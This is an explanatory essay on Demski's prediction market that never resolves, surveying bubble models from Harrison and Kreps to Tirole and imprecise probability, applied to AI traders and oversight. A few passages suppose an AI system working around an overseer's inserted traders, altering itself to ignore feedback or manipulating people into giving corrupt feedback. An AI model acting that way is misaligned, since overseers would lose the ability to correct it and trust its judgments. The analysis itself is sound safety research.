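In November 2025 Demski sketched a market that needs no resolution. Traders can buy and sell any good whose price lies between $0 and $1, even if it isn't a claim. Each day the market maker posts prices at which buy and sell orders match, so it takes no risk. Anyone who sells a good they don't own must keep $1 in reserve for each unit, enough to buy it back at the highest possible price.

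A trader's net worth is their cash plus the value of their holdings at current prices, minus the value of anything they owe. Demski allows outside events to fix a price but doesn't require them to, since a rich enough trader could also fix it from inside the market.

In Demski's example, Alice puts $0.70 on a good and Bob puts $0.30 against it. The market maker sets the price at $0.70, and Alice buys one unit. Bob sells one he doesn't own for $0.70, which together with his $0.30 makes the $1 he must keep in reserve. If the price falls to $0.50, Alice has lost $0.20 and Bob has gained $0.20.

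The price is $0.70 because no other price makes the orders match. At price p, Alice's money buys 0.70/p units, and Bob's lets him sell 0.30/(1 − p). These are equal when

p = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30) = 0.70.

So the price is Alice's share of the money bet. Her belief doesn't appear in the formula. She could think the good is worth $0.71 or $0.99, or have no view about its worth and expect to resell it for $0.80. If she had brought $2.70 instead, the price would have been $0.90.

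The next day, Alice owns one unit, and Bob has $1 in cash and owes one unit. At any new price q, her holdings are worth q and his are worth 1 − q. If both again bet everything they have, she wants the one unit she already owns, and he wants to owe the one unit he already owes. Neither places an order, so the market would clear whether the market maker posted $0.20, $0.50 or $0.90.

A third trader can at least stop the price from swinging forever. In Demski's sketch, all traders together never have more than $1, and trader number n starts with 1/2^(n+1) dollars. If the 20th trader spends everything when the price is below $0.40 and sells when it is above $0.60, its money grows by at least half on every round trip. After 36 round trips it would have more than all the money in the market, so the price can make at most 35. This bound is far tighter than the equivalent one for logical inductors,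 but the trader doesn't push the price towards $0.45 rather than $0.55, or towards one steady price below $0.40 rather than another if somebody is willing to sell there.

### Who gets rich

Blume and Easley describe one way markets can make good predictions. Traders with more accurate information grow richer, and prices come to reflect their views. But when traders' wealth depends on market prices, they grow richer by having better information about future prices, which may have little to do with the claim.

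The trader who is sure that Peano arithmetic is consistent buys one contract a day at a steady $0.30. Under logical induction, these purchases count as a growing gain in the worlds where the sentence is true. In Demski's market, the contracts are worth what they cost, so the trader gains nothing from being right until someone pays more for them.

Timing can matter more than accuracy. Suppose Alice bets only $0.40 of her $0.70 on Monday, while Bob bets all of his $0.30. The price is about $0.57, and Alice buys 0.7 of a unit from Bob. On Tuesday she spends her remaining $0.30. Bob has nothing left to bet against her, so the price rises to $1, the only price at which he can sell without needing extra money. Alice's holdings are now worth $1 and Bob's are worth nothing. A third trader with a cent to bet against her would bring the price down only to about $0.97. If the good is a contract on a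 false claim, Bob loses everything despite being right. Logical induction would have counted his position as worth at least $0.70 in the worlds where the claim is false, and he could have kept trading.

There are also reasons not to treat wealth as a measure of truth, even when a market works well. *Towards a formal scientific epistemology* points out that traders compete for wealth, but one theory can be true without making another less true. If a mostly correct trader splits its money among a hundred slightly different copies, each copy is still mostly correct but has a hundredth of the money. Since the largest profits come from betting against the consensus, a contrarian can outgrow more accurate traders who agree with most of the market. A comment on the essay adds that budgets in the logical inductor's construction are arbitrary to begin with, because the proof works for any ordering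 of the traders.

If everyone is an investor, the only reason to pay $0.70 is that someone else will pay at least as much later. A steady price of $0.20 would be just as well justified. Prices can also rise above what any holder thinks the good is worth, and economists call the excess a speculative premium. *What are universal inductors again* describes a logical inductor with no outside judge. It prices claims about an endless string of zeros and ones, such as "the 50th digit is 1", without ever seeing a digit. Its prices still converge, because the proof doesn't depend on what the publishing process reveals, but nothing connects the prices to the actual digits.

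### Who pays the collectors

The link between the price and the truth therefore depends on the collectors, and somebody has to decide how much money each one gets. Suppose one overseer funds reviewers who look for past incidents, and another funds reviewers who look for flaws in a plan's reasoning. Both markets could be coherent and converge, but to different prices for the same plan.

Demski accepts that the choice of whom to fund is subjective. People give the theorem publisher unlimited money because they trust proofs, which is itself a judgment. One reader replied to Demski that proofs eventually constrain what everyone believes in mathematics, whereas in philosophy this method seems to leave people with only the intuitions they started with. Two people with different intuitions could then reason forever and still disagree, even about a question that has a right answer.

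That objection is strong if the market is supposed to discover the truth from nothing. It matters less if the overseer already has some evidence and wants to combine it with other people's. For plans that will never settle, it makes sense to fund a reviewer with a good record on plans that did, although that record may not carry over. The overseer still has to choose the reviewer, and if an AI company funds only reviewers who are friendly to it, the market price will be biased in its favor.

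### Expectations that make themselves true

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, raised a related problem in a discussion with Demski. Suppose an AI system predicts its own actions, and a mechanism carries out whatever it predicts. Whether it predicts that it will stand up or stay seated, the prediction comes true, so learning from errors can't choose between the two. Byrnes thinks the human brain solves this with a separate system that evaluates expectations as good or bad.

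The same thing can happen in oversight. If a committee approves every plan whose price is above $0.50, a contract on "the committee will approve this plan" can trade at $0.95 or $0.05, and either price would correctly predict the decision. The contract settles in both cases, so settlement alone doesn't guarantee a unique price.

Demski agrees that something has to choose among self-consistent outcomes. Garrabrant and colleagues didn't specify how a logical inductor should pick among several sets of prices that all satisfy its traders, so a designer can add a rule. But Demski doesn't think the problem disappears if the system only makes predictions. People act on predictions, so publishing one is a kind of decision. Demski wants such systems to tell users when several predictions would each come true, and to leave the important choices to people.

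Byrnes also worried about overseers who use inserted traders to push beliefs away from the evidence, because a learning process that rewards accuracy would keep searching for ways around the intervention. Byrnes does not object if the overseer's traders only choose among equally consistent outcomes, and would describe that as giving the system preferences.

This second worry is much weaker for claims that never settle, because no outcome will ever reward the traders who work around the overseer. The overseer's influence therefore lasts longer, but a mistake by the overseer can also last as long as the claim stays open.

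### The missing guarantees

Demski has not proved that a market with complete feedback learns well. Existing theories of prediction guarantee accuracy on things the system eventually observes, and the system can use any unobserved hypotheses that help. Complete feedback would require good performance on everything traders can bet on, including claims that only soft judges ever assess. Demski expects a modified logical induction criterion would provide this, but has not stated one.

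Demski also leaves open whether a system can avoid two bad incentives at once. It might change itself to ignore future feedback that it regards as corrupt, which would be dangerous if it is wrong about what counts as corrupt. But if it doesn't guard against corrupt feedback, it might manipulate people into giving such feedback. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents preserve their own properties over time and sketches some positive results for agents that maximize expected utility, but those results don't concern markets of judgments.

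Demski's November 2025 market is also a sketch, without enough detail for a computer to run it. A second part, published a day later, covers the logic of the market's contracts, in which a claim and its negation need not follow the rules of classical logic. No third part had appeared by September 2026.

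## The view that resale expectations take over

A trader in Demski's market will pay $0.70 for a good they have no opinion about if they expect to sell it for $0.80. Economists have worried about this motive in stock markets since the 1930s. A share has no settlement date either, so anyone who doesn't plan to keep it forever has to guess what the next buyer will pay.

In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper competition. Readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to whoever came closest to the average choice. A sensible competitor ignores their own taste and guesses everyone else's. Since the others do the same, they all end up guessing "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) opens with this passage and expresses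 the comparison as a formula.

### Paying for the right to resell

Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, call investors speculative if they pay more for a share because they can resell it than they would pay if they had to keep it. In their model, several groups of investors have the same information but draw different conclusions from it, and never change their minds about how to read it. Each group has enough money to buy every share and cares only about expected profit. Nobody can sell short, meaning sell a share they don't own. The group that values the share most therefore buys all of it, and

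price today = the highest group's discounted expectation of (next dividend + next price).

Their example is a stock that pays either $1 or nothing each period, where $1 next period is worth $0.75 now. After a period without a dividend, group 1 thinks the chance of a dividend next period is 1/2, and group 2 thinks it is 1/3. After a period with a dividend, group 1 thinks the chance is 1/3, and group 2 thinks it is 3/4.

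| | Value to group 1 if it never sells | Value to group 2 if it never sells | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| After no dividend | $1.33 | $1.45 | $1.85 |
| After a dividend | $1.22 | $1.91 | $2.08 |

Group 2 values the stock more in both rows, so one might expect prices of $1.45 and $1.91. But then group 1 could buy at $1.45, wait for a dividend, collect it and sell to group 2 for $1.91. By group 1's estimate that plan is worth $1.75, so the price after a missed dividend has to be at least that high. Now group 2 can look forward to selling to group 1 at $1.75, which makes the stock worth $2.03 to group 2 after a dividend, and so on. The process stops at 24/13 and 27/13 dollars. (The paper gives the second figure as 2.04, but 27/13 is 2.08.)

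The same thing can happen to a prediction contract. Suppose a review of a research plan will appear tomorrow, and everyone thinks it is equally likely to be good or bad. Group A trusts reviews more than group B does.

| | YES is worth, to A | YES is worth, to B | Price without short selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a good review | $0.90 | $0.60 | $0.90 |
| After a bad review | $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
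| Today | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.65 |

Everyone agrees that the contract is worth $0.50 today, yet it trades at (0.90 + 0.40)/2, or $0.65. A buyer from group A plans to keep it after a good review and sell it to group B after a bad one. A buyer from group B plans the reverse. The extra $0.15 is a speculative premium.

Disagreement produces a premium only if the groups also swap places as the more optimistic one. If A's values were $0.90 and $0.40 and B's were $0.60 and $0.10, the contract would again trade at $0.65, but A would pay that to hold it to the end. *Conditions for bubbles to arise under heterogeneous beliefs* (Lee and Park, 2021) similarly finds, in a more realistic model, that no bubble forms if investors disagree only about the long-run level of dividends. An overseer who sees only the $0.65 price can't tell whether it includes a premium.

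### Overconfident traders

Harrison and Kreps don't explain why people with the same information keep disagreeing. Scheinkman and Xiong (2002), in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, suggest that each group overestimates the accuracy of its favourite source. Both groups see both sources and know that they weigh them differently, but neither changes its mind. Their estimates drift apart and cross again. Whoever owns the asset has an option to sell it when the other group becomes more optimistic, and the buyer gets the same kind of option.

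If trading is free, owners sell as soon as another trader's estimate exceeds their own. Each sale earns almost nothing, but sales are so frequent that the option to resell can be worth more than the asset's expected dividends. Scheinkman and Xiong set the degree of overconfidence from an experiment in which people's 98% confidence intervals contained the right answer only 60% of the time. With plausible values for the other parameters, the bubble was about eight times the volatility of the asset's underlying value. A contract worth at most $1 can't have a bubble that large, but the calculation suggests that small disagreements can matter if people trade often. Fees don't help much, because a trading tax of about 1.3% shrank the bubble by only 10%.

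Adding better-informed traders might not help either. Someone who knew how much opinions really fluctuate would value the resale option more than the overconfident owners do, and might outbid them even while thinking the asset itself was worth slightly less. Scheinkman and Xiong call this result only indicative, since their model has no such traders.

### YES and NO can't both carry a premium

The price of $0.65 depends on the ban on short selling, and most prediction markets have no such ban. A trader who creates a YES and NO pair for $1 and sells the YES has in effect sold YES short.

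In the same example, B would pay the most for the NO contract after a good review, at $0.40, and A would pay the most after a bad one, at $0.90. Without short selling, NO would therefore also trade at $0.65 today, and anyone could create a YES and NO pair for $1 and sell the two contracts for $1.30. The seller would make the $0.30 profit immediately, whether or not the claim ever settles, so the premium can't last on both contracts.

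Scheinkman and Xiong describe the stock-market version. A parent firm owns two subsidiaries whose gains and losses exactly offset each other. Investors disagree about each subsidiary but not about the parent, so both subsidiaries carry a premium, the parent carries none, and one subsidiary can cost more than the whole firm. They compare this with the technology company 3Com, whose market value was lower than that of its shares in its subsidiary Palm for over two months in early 2000. Investors had to wait for 3Com to hand out those shares, whereas a Polymarket trader can split a pair immediately.

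Pair creation doesn't force the price back to exactly $0.50, though. Harrison and Kreps ruled out short selling because groups with unlimited money would otherwise make unlimited bets against each other. With limited money, A buys YES after a good review and B buys NO, and the price is between $0.60 and $0.90, depending on who has more to spend. After a bad review it is between $0.10 and $0.40. Today's price is the average of the two, so it can be anywhere from $0.35 to $0.65.

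Under the Kelly rule, the price is the wealth-weighted average of beliefs. If A has 80% of the money after either review result, the price will be $0.84 after a good review or $0.16 after a bad one, and today's price is $0.50. Any other fixed split also gives $0.50, because A raises the price after a good review by as much as it lowers the price after a bad one. The premium returns only if wealth shifts toward whichever trader is more optimistic after the review. If A has 80% of the money after a good review but B has 80% after a bad one, the two prices are $0.84 and $0.34, and today's price is $0.59. That could happen on a public platform where new customers mostly arrive to buy YES. An overseer who sets the traders' budgets can prevent it.

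Another kind of bubble can occur even with free short selling. *Diagnostic Bubbles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) models traders who exaggerate recent news. Suppose the evidence so far should have moved the average trader 70% of the way from their starting opinion to the true value. If traders exaggerate everything they have learned by half, they move 105% of the way and overshoot. When they also buy for resale, they expect future buyers to get even more excited, so a small exaggeration can become a large bubble. The price collapses as the final date approaches and the chances to resell run out. With rational traders, the average price in the same model never overshoots. Creating pairs doesn't remove this error, because YES is overpriced by the same amount that NO is underpriced, so the two still add up to $1.

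Traders may also disagree about what is possible at all. Larsson (2018), in *Non-Equivalent Beliefs and Subjective Equilibrium Bubbles*, shows that such disagreement can produce bubbles even if the only restriction on traders is that they must stay solvent. A trader who is certain that a downturn can't happen bets as much as solvency allows, and goes bankrupt if it does happen.

### Prices that are high because they will be higher

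So far the traders have disagreed or made mistakes. A rational bubble needs neither, since everyone can correctly expect the price to keep rising. Suppose money earns interest at a rate r and a contract pays nothing during the coming year. Traders will hold it only if

price now = (expected price next year) / (1 + r).

The expected payout, discounted to today, satisfies this equation. So does that value plus an extra amount b, as long as

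b now = (expected b next year) / (1 + r).

The extra part has to grow at the rate of interest, so its expected size after n years is b × (1 + r)^n. Harrison and Kreps found the same extra term in their model and called it a sort of Ponzi scheme.

A prediction contract can't be worth more than $1, whereas a share price has no ceiling. A bubble of $0.10 growing at 4% interest would exceed $1 after 59 years. Traders who can work that out know that the last buyer would lose money and so won't buy. The buyer before that would then have no one to sell to, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier purchase, including today's. Scheinkman and Xiong also note that a rational bubble needs an asset with no final date and no maximum price. Their own resale premium needs neither, so it could appear in a contract whose traders are waiting for only one review.

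The problem appears much sooner with pairs of YES and NO contracts. Suppose everyone knows that a claim will never settle, and YES trades at $0.60 and NO at $0.40. At 4% interest, holders of YES need to expect a price of $0.624 next year and holders of NO need to expect $0.416, a total of $1.04. But a pair will still be worth only $1. At least one side would do better with the money in a bank, so traders will match up their contracts, redeem them and leave. Interest therefore drives traders out of the market rather than moving an unresolved claim to the right price.

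At zero interest, the equation requires only that today's price equal the price traders expect tomorrow. Any constant price satisfies this, so the price could stay at $0.20 or at $0.90. The price may also move, as long as it is fair in Doob's sense (a martingale). A fair price between $0 and $1 must converge, but the equation does not determine the value it converges to.

Paying interest on contracts, as Polymarket does in some markets, has the same effect. If the platform pays as much interest on a contract's market value as traders could earn elsewhere, waiting costs them nothing, but holding a contract at an unsupported price also costs them nothing.

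### Why rational traders might not speculate at all

In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved that private information alone can't give rational traders a reason to trade. Their example is a $1 bet between two people, here called Ann and Ben. Ann wins if a claim is true, and Ben wins if it is false. One of five signals occurs, and Ann and Ben each get only partial information about which one.

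| Signal | Probability that it occurs and the claim is true | Probability that it occurs and the claim is false | Ann learns | Ben learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose signal 3 occurs. Ann knows the signal is 3 or 4, so to her the claim is two-thirds likely to be true. Ben knows the signal is 2 or 3, so to him the claim is two-thirds likely to be false. Both seem to have a good bet.

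But each can learn from the other's willingness to bet. Ben would refuse after signal 1, when the claim is 80% likely to be true. So if Ann learns "1 or 2" and Ben still accepts, the signal must be 2, and she will probably lose. She should therefore refuse. By the same reasoning, Ben should refuse when he learns "4 or 5". That leaves signal 3 as the only case in which both accept, and there the odds are even. Once they see this, neither expects to gain, and even a slight dislike of risk stops the bet.

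The general theorem assumes that traders begin with no remaining reason to trade, for example because they have just finished an earlier round. It also assumes that they dislike risk or are indifferent to it, and that they agree on how likely each signal would be if the claim were true and if it were false. It must also be common knowledge that everyone finds the proposed trade acceptable, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The traders may still disagree about the claim itself, because they have already bet on that disagreement.

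Groups A and B violate the assumption about signals. A thinks a safe plan would get a good review 90% of the time, and B thinks 60%. A learns nothing new from B's wish to sell, because A already knows how B reads reviews and thinks B is wrong.

The theorem is a problem for an overseer, who wants traders to reveal what they know. Milgrom and Stokey show that prices can reflect all the private signals even if nobody trades, but they don't explain how the signals get into the price. *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, objects that they avoid this question by assuming every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price.

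In *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, Tirole (1982) reaches a similar result and lists four exceptions. Some traders may enjoy risk, start from different prior beliefs, trade irrationally or regardless of the price, or use the market as insurance. A subsidized market maker fits the third exception because it trades with anyone and accepts that it may lose. The subsidy gives informed traders something to win, but if the claim never settles, they can win it only by predicting later prices.

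Tirole also shows why a bubble needs either short-sighted traders or an endless supply of new traders. Suppose a stock pays $1 a year forever and traders value next year's money at half of this year's, so the stock is worth $1. Trader A sells it to B for $2, and they trade it back and forth each year after that for $3, $5 and $9. Each price is fair to someone who looks only one year ahead. But A could stop after the first sale and keep $2, and B could stop after selling it back and break even. Together they would have $2 from a stock worth $1, so those plans can't both succeed. With a fixed number of far-sighted traders, someone must be left holding the overpriced stock, which no trader wants.

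If a stock or contract has a final payout date, even short-sighted traders can't sustain a rational bubble, because the last price has to match the expected payout, and then so does the one before. (Laboratory traders often produce bubbles despite a known final date.)

In one respect, Tirole's argument does not apply to an unresolved contract backed by locked money. If YES stays at $0.60 and NO at $0.40, all the holders can leave together by redeeming their YES and NO pairs, so nobody is left holding a contract. The payouts add up to $1 per pair at any price. At zero interest, the adding-up argument therefore can't determine whether YES should trade at $0.60 or $0.20.

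### Why prices lean towards what everyone knows

Competitors in Keynes's beauty contest ignore their own taste. Allen and colleagues show that traders who plan to resell treat their own information similarly, even if they are rational and start from the same prior.

Suppose a contract will pay the score, between $0 and $1, that a panel gives a research plan. A published summary suggests $0.60. Each trader has also studied the plan privately. Their private readings contain errors but average $0.30, the score the panel will give. If the summary and a private reading are equally reliable, each trader weights them equally, and the average estimate is $0.45.

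Now suppose traders have to guess the average estimate instead of the score. Each trader knows that everyone else has seen the summary, but not what the others found privately. So the summary is a better guide to their opinions than to the score, and it gets more weight. The guesses average $0.525. If traders set each day's price by guessing the next day's, and learn nothing along the way, the price k days before the payout is

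price = (1 − w^k) × public estimate + w^k × true value,

where w is the weight a trader would put on a private reading when estimating the score directly. With w = 1/2, the price is $0.45 one day before the payout, $0.59 five days before and practically $0.60 ten days before. Collectively the traders know that the score will be $0.30, but little of that reaches the price until the end.

The further away the payout is, the closer the price gets to the public estimate. Allen and colleagues point out that this holds for any kind of information if traders share a prior. It makes the price far more predictable than in Demski's market, but it also filters out the information an overseer most wants, such as a flaw that only a careful reader would find. If the payout never comes, there is no last day from which to apply the formula backward, and at zero interest any constant price is again possible.

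The formula leaves out learning from prices. The full model includes it and adds random changes in supply so prices don't reveal everything. Its traders dislike risk and live for only two periods. Prices still lean towards public information on average, and they react slowly to changes in the asset's true value. The short lives exaggerate a concern that Allen and colleagues think longer-lived traders also have, for instance if they manage other people's money and can't wait years to be proved right.

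### AI traders with virtual money

These models describe people, so how well they fit AI traders depends on how the overseer builds the market. Copies of one language model come closer than people do to sharing a prior, and they will probably read a review in much the same way. That leaves little room for groups like A and B to swap places, so a resale premium should be small. If the copies receive different clues, each should treat another's bet as evidence, as Ann and Ben do. It is less certain that they will reason this far, since the language models in Galanis's experiment typically failed to combine their clues on the hardest puzzle.

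Shared training data also act like the published summary in the model of Allen and colleagues, because every trader has them and knows that the others do too. If traders give the shared data nine times the weight of a private clue, the private clue's weight, w, is 0.1, and two days before a payout the price would reflect only 1% of the gap between the public estimate and the truth. If the training data are misleading, or if the models all exaggerate recent news, their errors run in the same direction and nobody bets against them. Using different models would reduce this problem, but it could also bring back the disagreements that create a resale premium.

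Virtual money usually earns no interest and has no other use, so nothing discourages traders from holding a contract at an arbitrary constant price. Using virtual money removes one of Tirole's reasons to trade, since a program with no other assets has nothing to insure. Whether his other reasons apply depends on the market's rules. If a developer keeps only the richest program and deletes the rest, the programs have good reason to gamble. If the developer scores them every evening at current prices, they have reason to be as short-sighted as traders who live for two periods. Replacing bankrupt programs with new ones provides the endless supply of buyers that a bubble needs, and the logical inductor's construction likewise adds a new trader every day.

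An overseer could avoid most of this by fixing the budgets and scoring programs over long periods on claims that settle. Charging traders for holding contracts would help less. On a claim that never settles, the charge would work like the 4% interest rate, and the programs would redeem their pairs and stop trading without correcting the price.

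## The view that no single price is right

Traders can leave a market that never settles because their money could earn interest elsewhere. If settlement is certain but far away, the lost interest creates a range of prices at which nobody has a reason to buy either YES or NO. A similar range appears when traders can't put an exact probability on a claim. On this view, looking for the one correct price of an unresolved claim is a mistake, and the range is the better answer.

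### How waiting opens a gap

Suppose everyone gives a claim probability p, it will settle in T years, and money earns 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar paid at settlement is worth d = 1/1.04^T dollars today, and d is called the discount factor. A trader who plans to hold to the end and cares only about expected profit will pay at most d × p for YES and at most d × (1 − p) for NO. Because the two prices add up to $1, NO is that cheap only when YES costs more than 1 − d × (1 − p). So nobody opens a position while the price of YES is between

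d × p and 1 − d × (1 − p).

The width of this interval is 1 − d, whatever the claim's probability. For a claim that everyone thinks is 60% likely, the interval widens as follows.

| Years to settlement | Value today of $1 at settlement | Prices at which nobody buys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.96 | $0.58 to $0.62 |
| 10 | $0.68 | $0.41 to $0.73 |
| 25 | $0.38 | $0.23 to $0.85 |
| 50 | $0.14 | $0.08 to $0.94 |
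| 100 | $0.02 | $0.01 to $0.99 |

The midpoint is an unreliable summary. It equals 0.50 + d × (p − 0.50), so it moves towards $0.50 as settlement gets further away. If settlement is 50 years away, a claim that everyone thinks is 95% likely has a midpoint of about $0.56.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts*, derive the same gap by asking which traders stay out at a given price. If YES costs $0.80 and traders would need $1.10 at settlement to give up $1 now, anyone who thinks the probability of YES is between 0.78 and 0.88 doesn't trade. Most of that gap is above the price, so with typical spreads of opinion, more buyers than sellers drop out and the price falls towards $0.50.

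Disagreement can keep people trading in a market that settles years from now, but not if settlement is too far away. Alice, who thinks a plan is 90% likely to be safe, and Bob, who thinks it is 20% likely, can trade if the most she would pay for YES and the most he would pay for NO add up to at least $1. At 4% interest, they can't trade if settlement is more than about 13.5 years away. Beyond about 18 years, even someone certain that the claim is true won't bet against someone certain that it is false.

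Existing holders can still redeem their pairs and leave, but this doesn't narrow the price range, because any price in it gives both sides more than their contracts are worth to them.

### When settlement itself is uncertain

Now suppose the claim has only a probability s of settling at the end of the T years, and let p be the probability that it is true if it does settle. If unsettled contracts pay nothing, both contracts lose value and s × d replaces d in the formula. The operator could instead refund the purchase price. YES is then worth buying at price q only if

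q < d × [s × p + (1 − s) × q].

Solving this for q gives the original interval with s/(s + R) in place of d, where R is the interest a dollar would have earned by the end. The table compares the two rules for p = 0.60.

| | Certain to settle | Even chance, no payout otherwise | Even chance, refund otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interest | $0.60 | $0.30 to $0.80 | $0.60 |
| 10 years at 4% | $0.41 to $0.73 | $0.20 to $0.86 | $0.31 to $0.80 |
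| 50 years at 4% | $0.08 to $0.94 | $0.04 to $0.97 | $0.05 to $0.97 |

Without interest, a refund restores a single price even if settlement is very unlikely, but traders then have only a tiny incentive to correct the price. If YES is 20 cents too cheap and the claim has a 1% chance of settling, a buyer expects to make a fifth of a cent. At 4% interest, the gap for a one-year contract with the same chance of settling runs from $0.12 to $0.92. If an overseer investigated and settled a random 20% of such claims, the gap would shrink to between $0.50 and $0.67.

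Refunds cause a worse problem when the chance of settling depends on the answer. The blog post *Imprecise Probability I* describes an adversary who reveals the outcome if a claim is true and prevents settlement if it is false. Suppose a company will publish an audit of its AI system only if the audit is favourable, and a favourable audit is 20% likely. A contract on "the audit is favourable" either settles as YES or gets refunded, so traders will bid it up to almost $1 if money earns no interest. If unsettled contracts pay nothing instead, YES is worth $0.20 and NO is worth nothing, which leaves a gap from $0.20 to $1. That range is wide, but it contains the correct probability of 20%, unlike the refund market's price of almost $1.

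### Paying interest on the stakes

An obvious remedy for the cost of waiting is to let the stakes earn money. Antweiler's *Long-Term Prediction Markets* proposes that the operator invest the market's cash in a diversified portfolio that suits the traders' attitudes to risk.

Take the simpler case of a platform that pays 4% a year on the market value of each contract. If the price of YES stays at q until settlement, the interest and the expected payout are together worth

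d × p + (1 − d) × q

today. Traders will hold the contract at price q if this equals q, and for any finite T that happens only when q = p. The gap has closed. But a buyer who spots a wrong price gains just d × (p − q), which at 50 years is less than three cents on a contract that is 20 cents too cheap.

If the claim never settles, d is zero and the condition becomes q = q. Every price satisfies this, so interest doesn't lead traders to any particular price. Interest also doesn't help with contracts that might expire worthless. If they have an even chance of doing so, interest only brings the 10-year range of $0.20 to $0.86 back to $0.30 to $0.80.

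Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets*, tested the remedy on simulated markets that do settle. Each market had ten traders run by the language model GPT-5.2. Each trader had $10,000 and private evidence about an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. The market would settle in either four days or two years. Over two years, traders could instead earn a safe 8%, or an average of 20% with some risk.

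| | Four days | Two years | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 cents | 2.8 cents | 2.1 cents |
| Share of wealth in contracts | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Final gap between bid and ask | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

Paying interest removed about 83% of the extra error and brought back most of the money, though the gap between bid and ask stayed wide. The extra error was already small. When traders can earn 8% elsewhere, the formula allows the price of an event with a 5% chance to be anywhere from about $0.05 to $0.12, so the traders kept prices more accurate than the formula required. Traders have no reason to correct a price within the no-trade interval, but a market that starts near the right answer may stay there. Two years is also short compared with the cases in which the formula allows almost any price.

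### Beliefs that are themselves ranges

The traders so far have had exact probabilities in mind, but sometimes they might not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) repeats an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to see how this evidence could favour 0.41 over 0.38 as the probability that the next object is toothpaste.

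The theory of imprecise probabilities represents such a belief by a set of probabilities. The lowest and highest are called the lower and upper probabilities, and they can be read as prices. If Bob's probabilities for a claim run from 0.30 to 0.60, he expects to profit from buying YES below $0.30 or selling it above $0.60, whichever probability in the set he uses. Between those prices, the better side of the trade depends on which probability he uses, so a cautious Bob does nothing. If he instead thought the claim was exactly 45% likely, he would want to trade at any price other than $0.45.

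Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, turned this into a theorem about investors. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, restate it and illustrate it with an asset that pays $1 in a bad state and $3 in a good one. The investor gives the good state a weight of 0.4 and the bad state 0.3, and holds back the remaining 0.3 because the odds are unclear. When buying, the investor worries about the bad state and will pay at most 1 + 2 × 0.4, or $1.80. When selling short, the investor worries about the good state and wants at least 3 − 2 × 0.3, or $2.40. At any price in between, the investor neither buys nor sells. If the weights added up to 1, the two prices would be equal. Chateauneuf and Ventura show that, in this kind of model, investors have a no-trade interval exactly when they don't seek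 risk and their weights for an event and its opposite never add up to more than 1.

A market can still determine a price when individuals are reluctant to trade. *Endogenous indeterminacy and volatility of asset prices under ambiguity* (Mandler, 2013) shows that the price is usually determinate if society as a whole is richer in one state than in the other. At least one person must then be poorer in the bad state, and because that person knows which outcome to fear, they behave like an ordinary investor with a single probability. The indeterminacy appears when total wealth is the same in both states. In most economies this would be a coincidence, but Mandler shows that investment made to protect against the bad state can bring it about.

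A prediction market has this property almost by design, because each pair of contracts pays $1 whether the claim is true or false. If the claim doesn't affect what traders own outside the market, and their ranges overlap, any price in the overlap is an equilibrium. Suppose Alice's range is now 0.50 to 0.80 and Bob's is 0.30 to 0.60. Neither wants to trade between $0.50 and $0.60. A third person who has to buy a contract will pay Bob $0.60, and one who has to sell will get $0.50 from Alice, so the last traded price can move $0.10 without any news. Mandler finds the same sensitivity in asset prices, where a tiny change in supply can cause a large change in price. If the ranges don't overlap, Alice and Bob will trade, and the price again depends on how much each of them bets.

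AI traders with virtual money are close to this case because they own nothing outside the market. A company that would lose money if a plan went wrong is different, because it might buy NO as insurance. That would settle the price, but an overseer would learn more from it about the company's exposure than about the plan.

### When YES and NO need not add up to $1

If a question is sure to settle, someone who sells both YES and NO for a total of $0.50 will lose $0.50, because one of them will pay $1. This is a Dutch book argument, which shows that some prices are irrational because they guarantee a loss. It is the standard reason for making the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1.

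The argument fails if the contracts might never pay. Suppose a bookmaker pays $1 on YES if somebody establishes that a plan is safe, $1 on NO if somebody establishes that it isn't, and nothing otherwise. If there is a 50% chance of a verdict, and a 60% chance that any verdict is "safe", the fair prices are $0.30 for YES and $0.20 for NO. Buying both costs $0.50 and may return nothing. The range of $0.30 to $0.80 in the earlier table runs from the price of YES to $1 minus the price of NO.

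Weatherson's *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* defends a theory of probability suited to bets that may never settle. In intuitionistic logic, asserting a claim requires a proof of it, so "A or not A" isn't automatically true. A could have probability 0.30, its negation 0.20, and "A or not A" only 0.50. The probabilities of mutually exclusive claims still add as usual. Weatherson's Dutch book argument for these probabilities assumes that bets settle only if the outcome becomes known.

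Many-valued logics instead let a claim be partly true. "This plan is safe" might have a value of 0.30 and its negation 0.70, which still add up to 1. But a contract for "safe or not safe" that pays the larger value is worth $0.70 instead of $1, and one for "safe and not safe" that pays the smaller value is worth $0.30 instead of nothing. Contracts can work this way in Demski's market, where a good's price can stay between $0 and $1 forever. This approach suits vague claims, for which 0.30 could be a reasonable final answer, better than claims about a hidden flaw that either exists or doesn't.

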